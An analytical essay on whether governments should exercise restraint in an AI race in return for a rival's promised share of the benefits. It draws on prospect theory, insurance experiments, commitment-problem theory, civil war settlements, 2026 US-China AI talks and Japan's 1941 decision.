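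Wakker and colleagues base their own explanation on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. The theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, and a fire followed by a refusal to pay has a probability of only 1 in 20,000 a year. Using a weighting curve fitted to earlier experiments, the researchers calculated that a buyer would treat the 1% default risk as if it were about 23%.

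They also asked 57 business students in Chicago to compare two insurance policies. The first was certain to pay 99% of any claim, and the second had a 99% chance of paying the claim in full. Both pay the same on average, but the median student would pay 95% of the normal price for the first and only 50% for the second. If people feel the same way about a share of AI's benefits, a slightly smaller share would matter much less to them than a slight doubt about whether they would receive it.

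The answers in these surveys were hypothetical, but Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014) used real money in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance and implications for an insurer's solvency*. They asked 181 people in Germany to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth 800 euros, with a 5% risk of theft. Each person stated the most they would pay for each of four policies that differed only in their default risk. After the experiment, one randomly chosen participant received the 800 euros, and the rules of the game then applied to that money.

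The table shows the median offers of the 168 participants who were willing to pay something for insurance.

| Chance that the insurer would not pay | Median offer |
|---|---|
| 0% | €54 |
| 1% | €49 |
| 2% | €40 |
| 3% | €29 |

Expected utility theory would predict an offer of about 52 euros at a 3% default risk. Of the 168 participants, 129 still made an offer for every policy, and only 6 refused all but the policy with no default risk. So people typically responded to default risk by offering much less rather than refusing to buy.

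Buyers in real markets also respond to unreliability, but the evidence for Clarke's rise and fall is weak. Hill, Robles and Ceballos (2013), in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, worked with an insurer that offered rainfall policies in 72 of 110 villages. They randomized price discounts and the sites of three new weather stations, because a policy tied to a distant station is more likely to miss a farmer's loss. Only 6.8% of the sampled households bought a policy in 2011, and 4.0% in 2012. In 2011 a 10% price cut raised the share of buyers by 1.3 percentage points, and doubling the distance to the station lowered it by about the same amount.

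Both effects fit expected utility theory. Among households that faced an unfair price, demand also seemed to rise and then fall with risk aversion, as Clarke predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hill and colleagues suspect they had too few buyers to detect the pattern. Clarke's theorem is therefore supported by the mathematics and by scattered findings that the most cautious people buy least.

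The large discounts in the surveys don't fit expected utility, but the gap between theory and behaviour may be smaller when the stakes are higher. The calculation by Wakker and colleagues assumes that the loss is not ruinous, while the loss in the table above nearly is. In that table, a buyer with γ = 2 would pay up to 90 units for the policy that always pays and only about 47 for the one that pays nine claims in ten. The 10% default risk cuts her offer by almost half, even though she doesn't exaggerate small probabilities. If subordination is ruinous, expected utility alone gives a government good reason to demand a very reliable promise, and the dislike of unreliable insurance found in the experiments would strengthen that demand.

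### When nobody knows the default risk

The students and coin owners knew the exact probability that the insurer would not pay. Economists call a situation ambiguous when the probabilities are unknown, and they call a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones ambiguity aversion. A government weighing a rival's promise clearly faces ambiguity.

Biener and colleagues measured the effect with participants in the Philippines, where many insurers are new and buyers know little about their reliability. Telling people that the insurer had a 10% chance of not paying lowered the share who bought by 17.1 percentage points. Leaving the probability unknown lowered the share by a further 14.5 points. Risk-averse and ambiguity-averse participants reacted most strongly.

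The effect hardly faded with experience. Participants began with pessimistic beliefs about the insurer and adjusted them after their own claims, but they largely ignored what happened to others. In India, too, households that had received a payout were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy the following year, while payouts to other people in the village had no detectable effect. Only about 14 households had received a payout, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that payments to a government might reassure it more than a rival's good record with third countries.

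Peter and Ying explain why ambiguity lowers demand. Suppose an ambiguity-averse buyer thinks the default risk might be 5% or 15%, with 10% as the average. She gives more weight to the 15% case, so she buys as much cover as someone who is sure the risk is somewhat above 10%. The published version, *Do you trust your insurer?* (Peter and Ying, 2020), adds that greater ambiguity or a more pessimistic belief can raise demand, so the effect of extra uncertainty on a buyer who already faces some is less clear.

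Ambiguity aversion affects restraint in the same way as a lower q. Suppose a government thinks its rival is either 40% or 80% likely to pay the share, with equal probability, for an average of 60%. With even odds of winning, γ = 1 and B equal to D, the threshold for restraint is 55%, so the government should abstain. But if ambiguity aversion leads it to put two-thirds of the weight on the 40% case, it will act as though payment were 53% likely and race.

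But a government doesn't know its chance of winning either, whereas someone who declines insurance usually knows roughly how likely a fire or theft is. Suppose the government believes its chance is either 30% or 70%, and again puts two-thirds of the weight on the bad case. It will then act as though it had a 43% chance of winning, and the required trust falls from 55% to 48%. Restraint becomes the better choice again. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours whichever option has the better-understood odds, which can be either racing or restraint.

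### How far the comparison with AI races goes

A promised share resembles insurance most closely in when a default would hurt. An insurer's default hurts only customers who have suffered a loss. A promised share would likewise matter most once the rival had pulled far ahead, which is also when the rival could most easily withhold it.

But going without the guarantee can be much riskier for a government than for a homeowner. Most uninsured houses don't burn down, so an insurer's default adds a tiny risk to a small one. A government that races may have an even chance of losing. If it abstains and is 90% sure its rival will keep its promise, the remaining 10% risk is thousands of times the yearly risk that the Stanford students were asked to price. Their dislike of a tiny risk may therefore be a poor guide to how governments would treat a large one. The Philippine experiment comes closer, because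 it had a 10% default risk and a single choice between buying and not buying.

Racing might even be more attractive under prospect theory, which predicts that people give too much weight to the most extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Winning is the best outcome, and only a government that races can win. If B is below D, the worst outcome is a broken promise, which only a government that abstains can suffer. Giving too much weight to these two outcomes would then push a government towards racing, although nobody has tested this on choices this large.

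An insurer can also rely on the law of large numbers. It covers thousands of houses that rarely burn down together, so it can predict its total claims and hold enough money to pay them. Agencies can rate insurers on the record of many similar companies. Even so, when Zimmer and colleagues described a rating with an actual default risk of 0.3% a year, people guessed 8% on average. An offer to share the benefits of advanced AI would come from one rival, perhaps once, with no comparable record for estimating q.

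Insurance customers can sue an insurer that doesn't pay, and in many countries a guarantee fund pays some of the claims if an insurer collapses. Peter and Ying point out that these protections still leave doubt about how much a customer will receive and when. An abstainer would have much less protection, because no court could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to pay.

The insurer also has commercial reasons to be reliable. When Zimmer and colleagues used the offers from their experiment to model an insurance company, cutting its default risk from 1% to zero raised its value to shareholders by 42%, because customers would pay much more for certainty. The company could do even better by selling safe policies and then withdrawing its capital once customers had signed, but Zimmer and colleagues assume that regulators prevent this. A state that had won an AI race would have no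 regulator above it and would no longer need others to accept its promises.

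## How a promise of a share can fail

A government that has been offered a share of AI's benefits has to estimate q, the probability of payment, mostly by predicting what its rival will want to do when payment is due. By then, the technology that makes the share valuable will also have made the rival stronger.

### Breakout and refusal

A promise can fail in two ways, and which one an abstainer should fear depends on the deal. In a mutual pause, both parties stop or slow their work and plan to continue later on agreed terms. The danger is breakout, in which the rival secretly resumes development and gets far ahead before the other party notices. In a concession, one party lets the rival win in return for a share. The danger is refusal, in which the rival wins openly, as agreed, but then keeps everything.

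An abstainer that discovers a breakout early can go back to racing from behind, because it still has its laboratories and engineers. For example, a party with logarithmic utility might face the earlier payoffs (1,000 units for the share, 2,000 for winning and 1 for subordination) and think its rival is 30% likely to cheat. If it expects to catch two cheats in three, and would then have a 30% chance of winning the resumed race, the pause is worth as much to it as a simple promise that is 77% likely to be kept, even though the rival is only 70% likely to keep its word. Better verification of what the rival is building would raise the 77% figure.

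If the winner refuses to pay, the abstainer will notice, but that doesn't help it, because it has no programme to restart or one too far behind to be worth restarting. Its q therefore depends almost entirely on the winner's motives after the victory.

Some deals face both dangers. If a pause has a 90% chance of surviving, and the leading state then has an 80% chance of honouring the agreed division, the share arrives 72% of the time. If utility is logarithmic and a broken promise is as bad as a lost race, a party with even odds of winning needs a 55% chance of receiving its share, so 72% is enough. A party that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning needs 77%, so it should race.

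### The party that performs first

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considered covenants that both parties are to carry out later, with no power above them that can force either one to do it. He thought any reasonable suspicion made such a covenant void, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition". Whoever performs first, he wrote, betrays himself to his enemy. When one side concedes an AI race in return for a promised share, it performs first, by not building, and the winner pays afterwards.

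In the next chapter Hobbes answers a character he calls the Fool, who asks why he should keep a covenant once the other side has done its part. Hobbes replies that nobody survives for long without allies, and that people will accept a known covenant-breaker as an ally only by mistake. That is a good reason for most people and states to keep their covenants, but a weak one for a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which would not need allies.

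The political scientist James Fearon brought the problem into the modern study of war with *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so he asked why they don't agree on the division that the fighting would have produced. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises when both sides want a promise kept but one will later gain by breaking it. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if neither is bluffing and the rising state plans no attack.

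A small example shows how a bargain can fail. Two equally strong states have 100 units of income a year to divide for eleven years. A war in any year would give the winner all the income from that year on, but the damage would cut it to 80 units a year. War in the first year is therefore worth 440 units on average to each state. An even split in peace would give each of them 550, so both prefer it.

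Suppose both know that from the second year on, one state would win a war nine times in ten. War would then be worth 72 units a year to the rising state, so the declining state could get at most 28 in any settlement. Even if the rising state handed over its entire first year's income, the declining state would receive no more than 380 units over the eleven years. It does better by fighting at once, which gives each state 440 on average. An even split would give each state 550, so the rising state would also rather commit to one than fight now. But nobody can hold it to the split in the second year, and the declining state knows this.

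Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, a bargain is possible if the rising state's later chance of victory is at most 82.5%. It is also possible if the chance climbs from 50% to 90% in ten equal yearly steps. The declining state could then accept an income that starts at 58 units and falls to 26, and neither side would gain by fighting in any year.

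Slow change allows this because each year's payment can match that year's balance of power. People who expect a decisive advantage from AI predict a sudden shift instead. If they are right, Powell's condition for a breakdown is likely to hold, but it may not if progress is gradual and rivals stay close.

Fearon also considered bargains over sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which resisted partly because it feared that giving way would make later demands harder to refuse. An AI programme is similar, because a government that trades it for a share gives up its main means of making the rival pay.

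### Penalties that stop binding, and leaders who change

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this literature to AI from the likely winner's side. They ask how the United States, if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning destroy their sovereignty. Their motive is American security, since a government that expects to be trampled may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

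The promise they study is easier to keep than a promise to pay, since it requires only that the winner leave others alone. Even so, they find that it is hard to make credible in the worst case, where everyone is certain that the United States will get the advantage. A promise to hand over a large part of the gains should be even harder to make credible.

They call one difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty must still deter a state after it has become vastly stronger and richer, and one that would deter it today may be trivial by then. In Drexler's thousandfold expansion, a winner that keeps everything gets 500 units more than it would from an even split. A fine equal to everything it owned before the expansion, half a unit, would take back a thousandth of those extra units.

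All the usual ways of making a promise believable run into this problem. One is for a state to ensure that breaking the promise would hurt it, for example by committing publicly so that its reputation is at stake. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. Foreign governments punish a state that cheats by treating it worse later, but a dominant state might no longer care.

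A state could also try to prove its good faith by paying a cost in advance. This works if only a sincere state would pay it. But an aggressive state has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough, so it will pay the same cost and wait. Continuing costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same defect, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its word. A penalty changes the winner's incentives only if it depends on the promise being broken. Patell and Guest therefore find two other options more promising: escrow, where a third party holds assets that the winner would forfeit, and foreclosure guarantees, which would make it technically difficult or impossible for the winner to trample the others.

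The type-shift problem is that the intentions of those who promise a share may change. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, perhaps most of all when overwhelming power comes within reach. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, so evidence that it is benign today is evidence that it will be benign later. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be credible from a state with fixed intentions can fail when intentions may change.

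A share paid over decades is especially exposed to changes of government. An American promise made in 2026 would pass to a new president in January 2029. If each new government were 95% likely to keep paying, the payments would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten changes of government. Regular diplomacy can help a little, because it gives the other side fresh evidence about the current leaders. But a government can give private assurances without giving anything up, and Patell and Guest think such assurances would have to accompany stronger measures.

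### Sharing benefits and sharing power

How easily a promise can fail also depends on what the winner has promised. Some writers on AI governance distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something valuable, such as money, medicines or monitored access to an older AI model, without much change in the balance of power. Power-sharing strengthens the recipient relative to the winner, for example through unrestricted use of the strongest models, advanced military technology, or a vote on how the winner develops and uses its systems.

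A very large payment that the provider can't take back begins to look like power-sharing, because the recipient can spend it on weapons or AI. The half share in the standard argument is large enough to count as power-sharing, since it would leave the abstainer as rich as the winner.

Anyone designing a deal faces an awkward choice between sharing benefits and sharing power. Benefits are easy to give but also easy to withdraw. A company that lets foreign customers use its model over the internet can cut them off in an afternoon, whereas it can't take back a copy of the model once it has handed one over. Power is harder to withdraw, and it helps the recipient insist on whatever else it was promised. But the features that make the abstainer want power also give a winner that expects conflict good reason to refuse to share it.

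A government asked to close its own advanced AI programme would probably want power in return. It might accept benefits instead for a smaller concession, such as adopting safety rules or controlling the spread of dangerous models. The Marshall Plan, through which American aid helped rebuild Western Europe after 1945, is a precedent for sharing benefits out of self-interest. The United States wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union and markets for its goods, but a state with no serious rival left would have less need of either.

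Supporters of benefit-sharing suggest ordinary ways to build trust, such as a record of kept promises, ratified treaties, inspections, stated penalties and exchanges in small reversible steps. They concede that these tools may stop working late in the development of AI, because a dominant state could break any commitment without consequences. Reversible steps, for example, protect the side that holds back while it can still restart its programme and catch up, but that protection shrinks as its rival's lead grows.

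### Why a winner might pay anyway

A winner might still pay, because its utility is concave too. If it is already very rich, a small payment barely lowers its utility. With 2,000 units and logarithmic utility, giving away 20 lowers the winner's utility by 0.01. For a party that would otherwise have 1 unit, receiving those 20 units raises utility by 3.0.

A motive that is weak in everyday politics could then be strong enough. If the winner's leaders disliked breaking their word as much as losing a tenth of the country's wealth, they would pay a share of up to 200 units but refuse to pay 1,000. A smaller promise is more believable, but it is worth less to the abstainer. If a broken promise is as bad as a lost race, an abstainer with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning the race must be 72% confident of being paid to accept 200 units, but only 55% confident to accept 1,000. The size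 of the share hardly matters to a very cautious abstainer, who should therefore take the more believable promise.

The argument fails if the winner wants supremacy for its own sake, or fears that its rival will use the money to recover.

Reputation and values may still give a dominant country some reason to keep its promise. Patell and Guest think even a dominant United States would probably lose something by ruining its reputation. It could use AI to outgrow its rivals and be admired for it, or trample them and rule as a tyrant. They add that this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself.

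They put more weight on uncertainty. Other governments may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample them. These governments may also expect to catch up later, in which case a promise only has to hold until then. In any of these cases, a modest increase in trust might dissuade a government from starting a preventive war.

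Doubts about whether a winner could dominate are less reassuring for a government choosing between restraint and racing. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a winner could dominate. It expects a 30% chance of payment from a dominant rival and a 90% chance from a rival that still needs others. The average chance of payment is 66%, above the required 55%, but the likely failures are concentrated in the cases where failure means subordination. If dominance is possible, racing gives the government a 50% chance of escaping subordination, while restraint gives it 30%. If dominance is impossible, the loser of a race is not subordinated, so the choice matters much less. With logarithmic utility, and with racing and restraint worth about the same when nobody can dominate, the government should race despite the 66% average.

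In the formula, q should therefore be the probability that a rival able to refuse would still hand over the promised share. Uncertainty about dominance makes war less attractive because war is terrible even when the threat turns out to be imaginary. Racing does less damage than war, so the same uncertainty is a weaker reason to stop racing.

### Armies that had to disarm

No state has yet won an AI race and had to decide whether to hand over the share it promised. Civil war settlements are a closer parallel than most, because the weaker side often has to give up its means of enforcing the bargain before it receives what the other side promised. The political scientist Barbara Walter studied such settlements in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997).

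Walter compared wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. About 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only about 20% of civil wars did. Most other civil wars ended with one side destroyed, expelled or forced to surrender. After making peace, states keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, but rebels usually have to disband their forces and live under a government that may include their enemies. Rebels know beforehand that they will be most vulnerable just after they disarm.

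If that fear is the obstacle, outside protection during the disarmament should remove it. Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when another state or an international organisation agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed without such a guarantor. This strongly supports the commitment problem as an explanation, although she studied only 41 civil wars, about eight of which ended in a lasting settlement.

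Later researchers checked whether outsiders offer guarantees mainly where peace is already likely. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) examined ceasefires in civil wars after the Cold War. Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison understates their effect. After accounting for this, she found that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half, which is well short of the perfect record in Walter's sample.

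Fortna also found that lightly armed missions, present with both sides' consent, did about as well as missions with a mandate to use force. So a guarantor that can't defeat the stronger party can still help by monitoring, by preventing accidents from escalating, and by making aid and recognition depend on good behaviour. Those methods work on a party that still wants something from outsiders, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage is less likely to want anything from them.

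Power-sharing seems to help as well. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars from 1945 to 1998 in *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003). Peace was more likely to last when the settlement divided power in more areas, such as the army, territory and the economy as well as political office. This fits the suspicion that an abstainer would do better with some control than with an allowance.

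The parallel with AI has limits. Walter's 20% is the proportion of wars that ended by negotiation, not an estimate of q. The combatants she studied had also been killing each other, which the United States and China have not. But a guarantor in a civil war is often stronger than both sides, and rebels need its protection mainly for a few dangerous years. In an AI race between the two most powerful states, no outsider could overpower the winner, and the danger might never end. Ukraine and Libya gave up weapons in return for assurances, but neither had a guarantor committed to fighting for it.

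### What Washington and Beijing have promised

President Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two sides agreed on eight outcomes. The seventh, as listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. This item makes benefits a subject for discussion but doesn't commit either side to give the other anything. Other items are more specific, including reciprocal tariff cuts covering 30 billion dollars of trade and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

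The White House described the same arrangement but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it remained unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Any body with the authority to enforce a division of AI's benefits would almost certainly count as global governance.

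Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods could eventually help against breakout if each side learned enough to judge what the other's systems can do, but it would not help against refusal.

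Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese government's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

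Bessent reported the most definite result the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account contains only the general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

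Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The understanding on military AI is therefore compatible with a race, because it limits how the two countries may use AI in war but not how fast they develop it.

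Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI with the other in return for restraint, and neither has agreed to pause. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China is a private writer's suggestion, and the offer would come when China had the least power to enforce it. If either government gave up the race now, it would have no promised share. Neither can estimate q for an actual offer because none exists yet.

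## Whether a broken promise is as bad as a lost race

A government that doubts its rival's word also has to guess how bad a broken promise would be. A common guess is that it would be exactly as bad as a lost race. On that view, a government that expects its rival to cheat should race, because it has nothing to lose by racing.

### The argument from having nothing to lose

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

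1. The rival will probably break its promise of a share.
2. A broken promise would leave the abstainer where a lost race would have left it.
3. Racing offers at least some chance of winning.
4. Racing cannot lead to anything worse than subordination.

The last premise is false if racing raises the risk of a catastrophe for both winner and loser, but the argument has other weaknesses even if it doesn't.

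Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and he thought a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out so easily. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that if a rival builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it, the side that held back cannot retaliate. In his words, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 EA Forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both writers and rejects the argument. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

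Others expect officials to think this way but don't recommend it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

A party has nothing to lose by racing only if the promise is certain to fail. Otherwise, racing means giving up the chance of receiving the share. When B equals D, racing is better at every level of caution only if the party is at least as likely to win as its rival is to pay, and the first and third premises don't establish that. A government with a 50% chance of winning can infer it from "the promise will probably fail", because the rival is then less than 50% likely to pay. A government with a 10% chance of winning can't, because a rival that will probably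 cheat may still be 20% likely to pay.

### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance scholar, built a model around a similar argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of building it and collects the prize if the system works as intended. If it goes wrong, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Tan assumes the second state gets almost none of the prize.

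For example, AGI might be worth 200 units, cost 40 to build and have an 80% chance of working as intended. If it fails, each state loses 1,000. A state that deploys first expects to gain 160 from the prize, lose 200 from the risk of catastrophe and spend 40 on building, for a total of −80. If its rival deploys first, it expects −200, because it faces the same risk without the prize. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

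Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 50 to 300 units in the example. A worse catastrophe would widen the region by raising its upper end. The lower end would not move, because the catastrophe harms both states whichever one deploys.

The states in Tan's model are risk-neutral, so caution plays no part in the result. The model also gives a state that raced and came second the same payoff as a state that never raced, so Tan assumes that B equals D and doesn't derive it. Finally, each state compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because he is modelling a race already under way, but a government considering an agreement also wants to know what happens if both sides stop.

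Tan argues that even a slim chance of controlling AGI is better than the zero chance left to the second state. A promised share would replace that zero with q, and Tan considers sharing the prize. In the example, a guaranteed 45% share for the second state would raise the lower end of the region from 50 units to 500, so neither state would deploy for a prize of 200. But he assumes that the winner pays. If each state intended to pay but thought its rival only 50% likely to do so, the lower end would fall to about 154, and both would deploy for that prize.

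Tan also made the case to general readers in a 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He writes that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" as worse. Defeat is guaranteed only if the other side is certain to race and certain not to share.

### What a beaten racer and a cheated abstainer have left

A state that has raced and lost still has laboratories, engineers, computing power and models that may be only months behind the winner's. Those models might help it defend its networks and nuclear forces, and the winner might make concessions in return for closing the programme. An abstainer has already given up its programme, and with it its bargaining power and any quick way back into the race. These are reasons to expect B, the payoff from a broken promise, to be below D, the payoff from a lost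 race.

A broken promise might also be less bad than a lost race. Racing can provoke sabotage, cyberattacks or a preventive war, which an abstainer might avoid. The winner may be less hostile to a country that stood aside than to one that raced it to the end, although a winner that has just cheated a country might expect it to seek revenge. A winner could break its promise only in part. If it paid a hundredth of a promised 1,000 units, the abstainer would have 10 units instead of 1. And a leader with no close pursuer can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, which might give the abstainer extra years of independence before anyone could dominate it.

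The table shows how much each of these could matter. Its first row uses the earlier figures (D and B are both 1, the share is 1,000, and winning is worth 2,000), and each later row changes one thing. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| What changes | Even odds, γ = 1 | Even odds, γ = 2 | 10% chance of winning, γ = 1 | 10% chance of winning, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: B equals D | 55% | 50% | 11% | 10% |
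| A beaten racer can bargain its programme for 5 units | 67% | 90% | 32% | 82% |
| A beaten racer has a one-in-ten chance of catching up and getting a half share | 60% | 55% | 20% | 19% |
| A cheated abstainer still receives 10 units | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflict halves what a beaten racer has left | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The percentages are the required trust. At γ = 2, a party can abstain without any trust if B is at least D divided by the chance of losing. B must be at least twice D for a party with even odds, but only about 11% above D for a party with a 10% chance of winning.

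Extra years of independence would make a broken promise less bad, as in the fourth row. The size of the effect would depend on how much a government values years of freedom that end in subordination, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

Nuclear weapons could make the difference between B and D less important. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, there will still be "pretty significant limits" on what a winner can force on a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose a surviving arsenal guarantees its owner 100 units however the race ends. The required trust at even odds is then 65% at γ = 1 and 53% at γ = 2. Both figures are higher than in the first row because the guarantee makes losing the race less harmful. But at γ = 2, a broken promise that left the abstainer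 0.9 units worse off than a lost race would now raise the required trust by only about half a percentage point, compared with the earlier rise from 50% to 95%.

The reasons for putting B below D also depend on the loser keeping something that matters. A programme a few months behind is worth bargaining over only if the winner can't shut it down, and a decisive strategic advantage would let the winner do that. The reasons for putting B above D are more robust, because however dominant the winner is, destruction avoided during the race stays avoided, and the winner may pay a little or hold less of a grudge. So the people who fear a lost race most because they expect the winner's power to be total have the least reason to think that a cheated abstainer would be worse off than a beaten racer. If the advantage is less than total, B may well be below D, but both outcomes are also less terrible.

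### Long odds

The argument is weakest for a laggard, which needs little trust if B equals D. In the second row of the table, a party with a 10% chance of winning needs 82% trust at γ = 2, but that row probably overstates a laggard's bargaining position. A programme six months behind the winner's might be worth 5 units in a negotiation, while one five years behind might be worth almost nothing.

Roussel and colleagues reach a compatible result in their model of a moratorium, where the temptation to sprint by cutting corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level. They call racing "a suicide mission" for a laggard that considers losing control of AI bad enough.

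They also describe a situation in which a laggard does have good reason to race. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause, giving the laggard a chance to overtake it. A party that has poor odds against a rival at full speed may therefore have fair odds against one that is keeping to an agreement. A government that applies the argument to a mutual pause should use the odds against a paused rival.

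### Gambles that have nothing to do with caution

People who are behind often take risks anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a development race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

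Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The stakes were small and no promise was involved, so the experiment mainly shows that people can race hard for reasons that measured risk aversion doesn't explain.

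One such reason applies to leaders. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke modelled a leader who is losing a war and expects voters to remove him for it. He has little more to lose personally if the war gets worse, but a lucky victory would save his career, so he fights on when his country would do better to settle. The term "gambling for resurrection" comes from insolvent banks that make risky loans because their depositors, or the state, will bear any further losses.

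Hein Goemans tested a related idea in *War and Punishment* (2000) with data on the fates of leaders who fought wars from the early nineteenth century onwards. Democratic leaders who lost a war usually lost office but little else. Dictators could often survive a modest defeat by repressing their opponents. Leaders of regimes in between were likely to face exile, prison or death after either a modest or a disastrous defeat. Goemans argued that these leaders therefore had reason to fight on and raise their demands when the war went badly, and traced this pattern in Germany's conduct of the First World War.

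A leader like that can be right that a broken promise and a lost race would be equally bad for him, even though his country would be much better off with the broken promise. A cautious country (γ = 2) with even odds, B = 10 and D = 1 would choose restraint even with no trust that the rival will pay. A leader who would lose everything under either a broken promise or a lost race needs to think the rival is at least 50% likely to pay, so he will race if he thinks the chance is only 40%.

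Another reason is that people dislike a certain loss. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble loses more on average, 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the sure 3,000. Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people judge outcomes against a reference point and seek risk below it. A government that regards restraint as a sure loss from its present position may therefore seek risk and prefer a race, even if the race has a worse average result.

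Dominance also favours racing when a broken promise is as bad as a lost race (B equals D) and the rival is no more likely to pay than the party is to win. A government should then race whatever its attitude to risk, so an official who says that caution requires racing is right to support it but wrong about the reason.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders made most of the argument in 1941 and acted on it. Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In the summer of 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil supply. Japan could either give up much of what it had conquered in return for renewed trade, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States.

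Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, described waiting as a slow defeat in his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano* to the Imperial Conference of 6 September. He said that oil stocks were shrinking every day, and that by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be so advanced that Japan would struggle to oppose them. He also said that Japan had no means of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight, and that even a great naval victory would not end the war. He still urged the conference to avoid any war that could be avoided. According to the memoir of the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, Nagano had compared Japan the day before to a patient who would gradually decline if left alone but might be saved by a very dangerous operation.

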